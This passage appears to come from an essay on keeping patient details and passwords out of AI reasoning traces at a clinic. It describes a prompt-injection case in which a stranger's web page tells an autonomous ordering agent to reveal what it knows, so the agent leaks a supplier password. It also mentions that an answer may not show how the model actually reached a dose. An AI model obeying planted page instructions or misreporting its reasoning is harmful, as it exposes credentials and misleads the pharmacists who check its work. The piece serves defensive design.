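With a letter-writing assistant, the clinic can put placeholders in the prompt instead of Marsh's name and address and have software fill them in afterwards. Those details then never enter the trace, so there is no need to ban them from the reasoning. The clinic also has little reason to keep the trace of a routine letter, and can delete it in case the software missed something.

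The letter would be harder to protect if it had to explain a test result, because the model would need the result itself, and a reader who knew the appointment date might work out whose result it was. Removing the name would still help, but the clinic would also have to limit who can read the trace.

A model that calculates doses needs Marsh's weight unless a tool does the calculation, so a strict ban would risk wrong doses. The clinic would do better to remove everything the calculation doesn't need, such as her name and address, and let the model reason freely about her weight.

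Deleting the trace would be a mistake here, because if the dose turns out to be wrong, a pharmacist will want to know whether the model used the weight from May or June. The clinic can store the trace with Marsh's medical record, under the same access rules. Anyone allowed to open the record can already see her weight, so the trace reveals little more. Copies in general error logs would lack those protections, so the clinic should redact them or not make them.

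If the model's reasoning is hidden from the pharmacist, the clinic could require the answer to include the weight, the date it was recorded and the formula. The pharmacist could then check the calculation, though the answer might not show how the model actually reached the dose.

Suppose the clinic's model can act on its own and uses a password to log into a supplier's website and order medication. It also reads web pages written by strangers, and one of those pages could contain an instruction to reveal what the model knows. Restricting who can read the log doesn't help against this, because the model itself would send the password out.

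The case for restricting content is strongest for passwords and keys. The model doesn't need to reason about the characters of a password, and a program can search for them exactly. Reasoning can also expose these secrets. Panfilov and colleagues examined published agent sessions and found 33 passwords and 62 keys for online services in the hidden reasoning.

But training a model to leave the password out is not safe enough. Even the best models in Puerto and colleagues' password test had trace privacy scores of only 90 to 92 out of 100 after training. If an agent wrote its password in one trace out of ten, and the traces were independent, the chance of at least one leak in ten tasks would be

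1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Keeping the password out of the prompt is safer. A separate login tool can store it and enter it only on the supplier's real website, so the model can log in by calling the tool without seeing the password. A filter for the exact string can be a second safeguard in case the password reaches the model another way, such as through a page that displays it after login.
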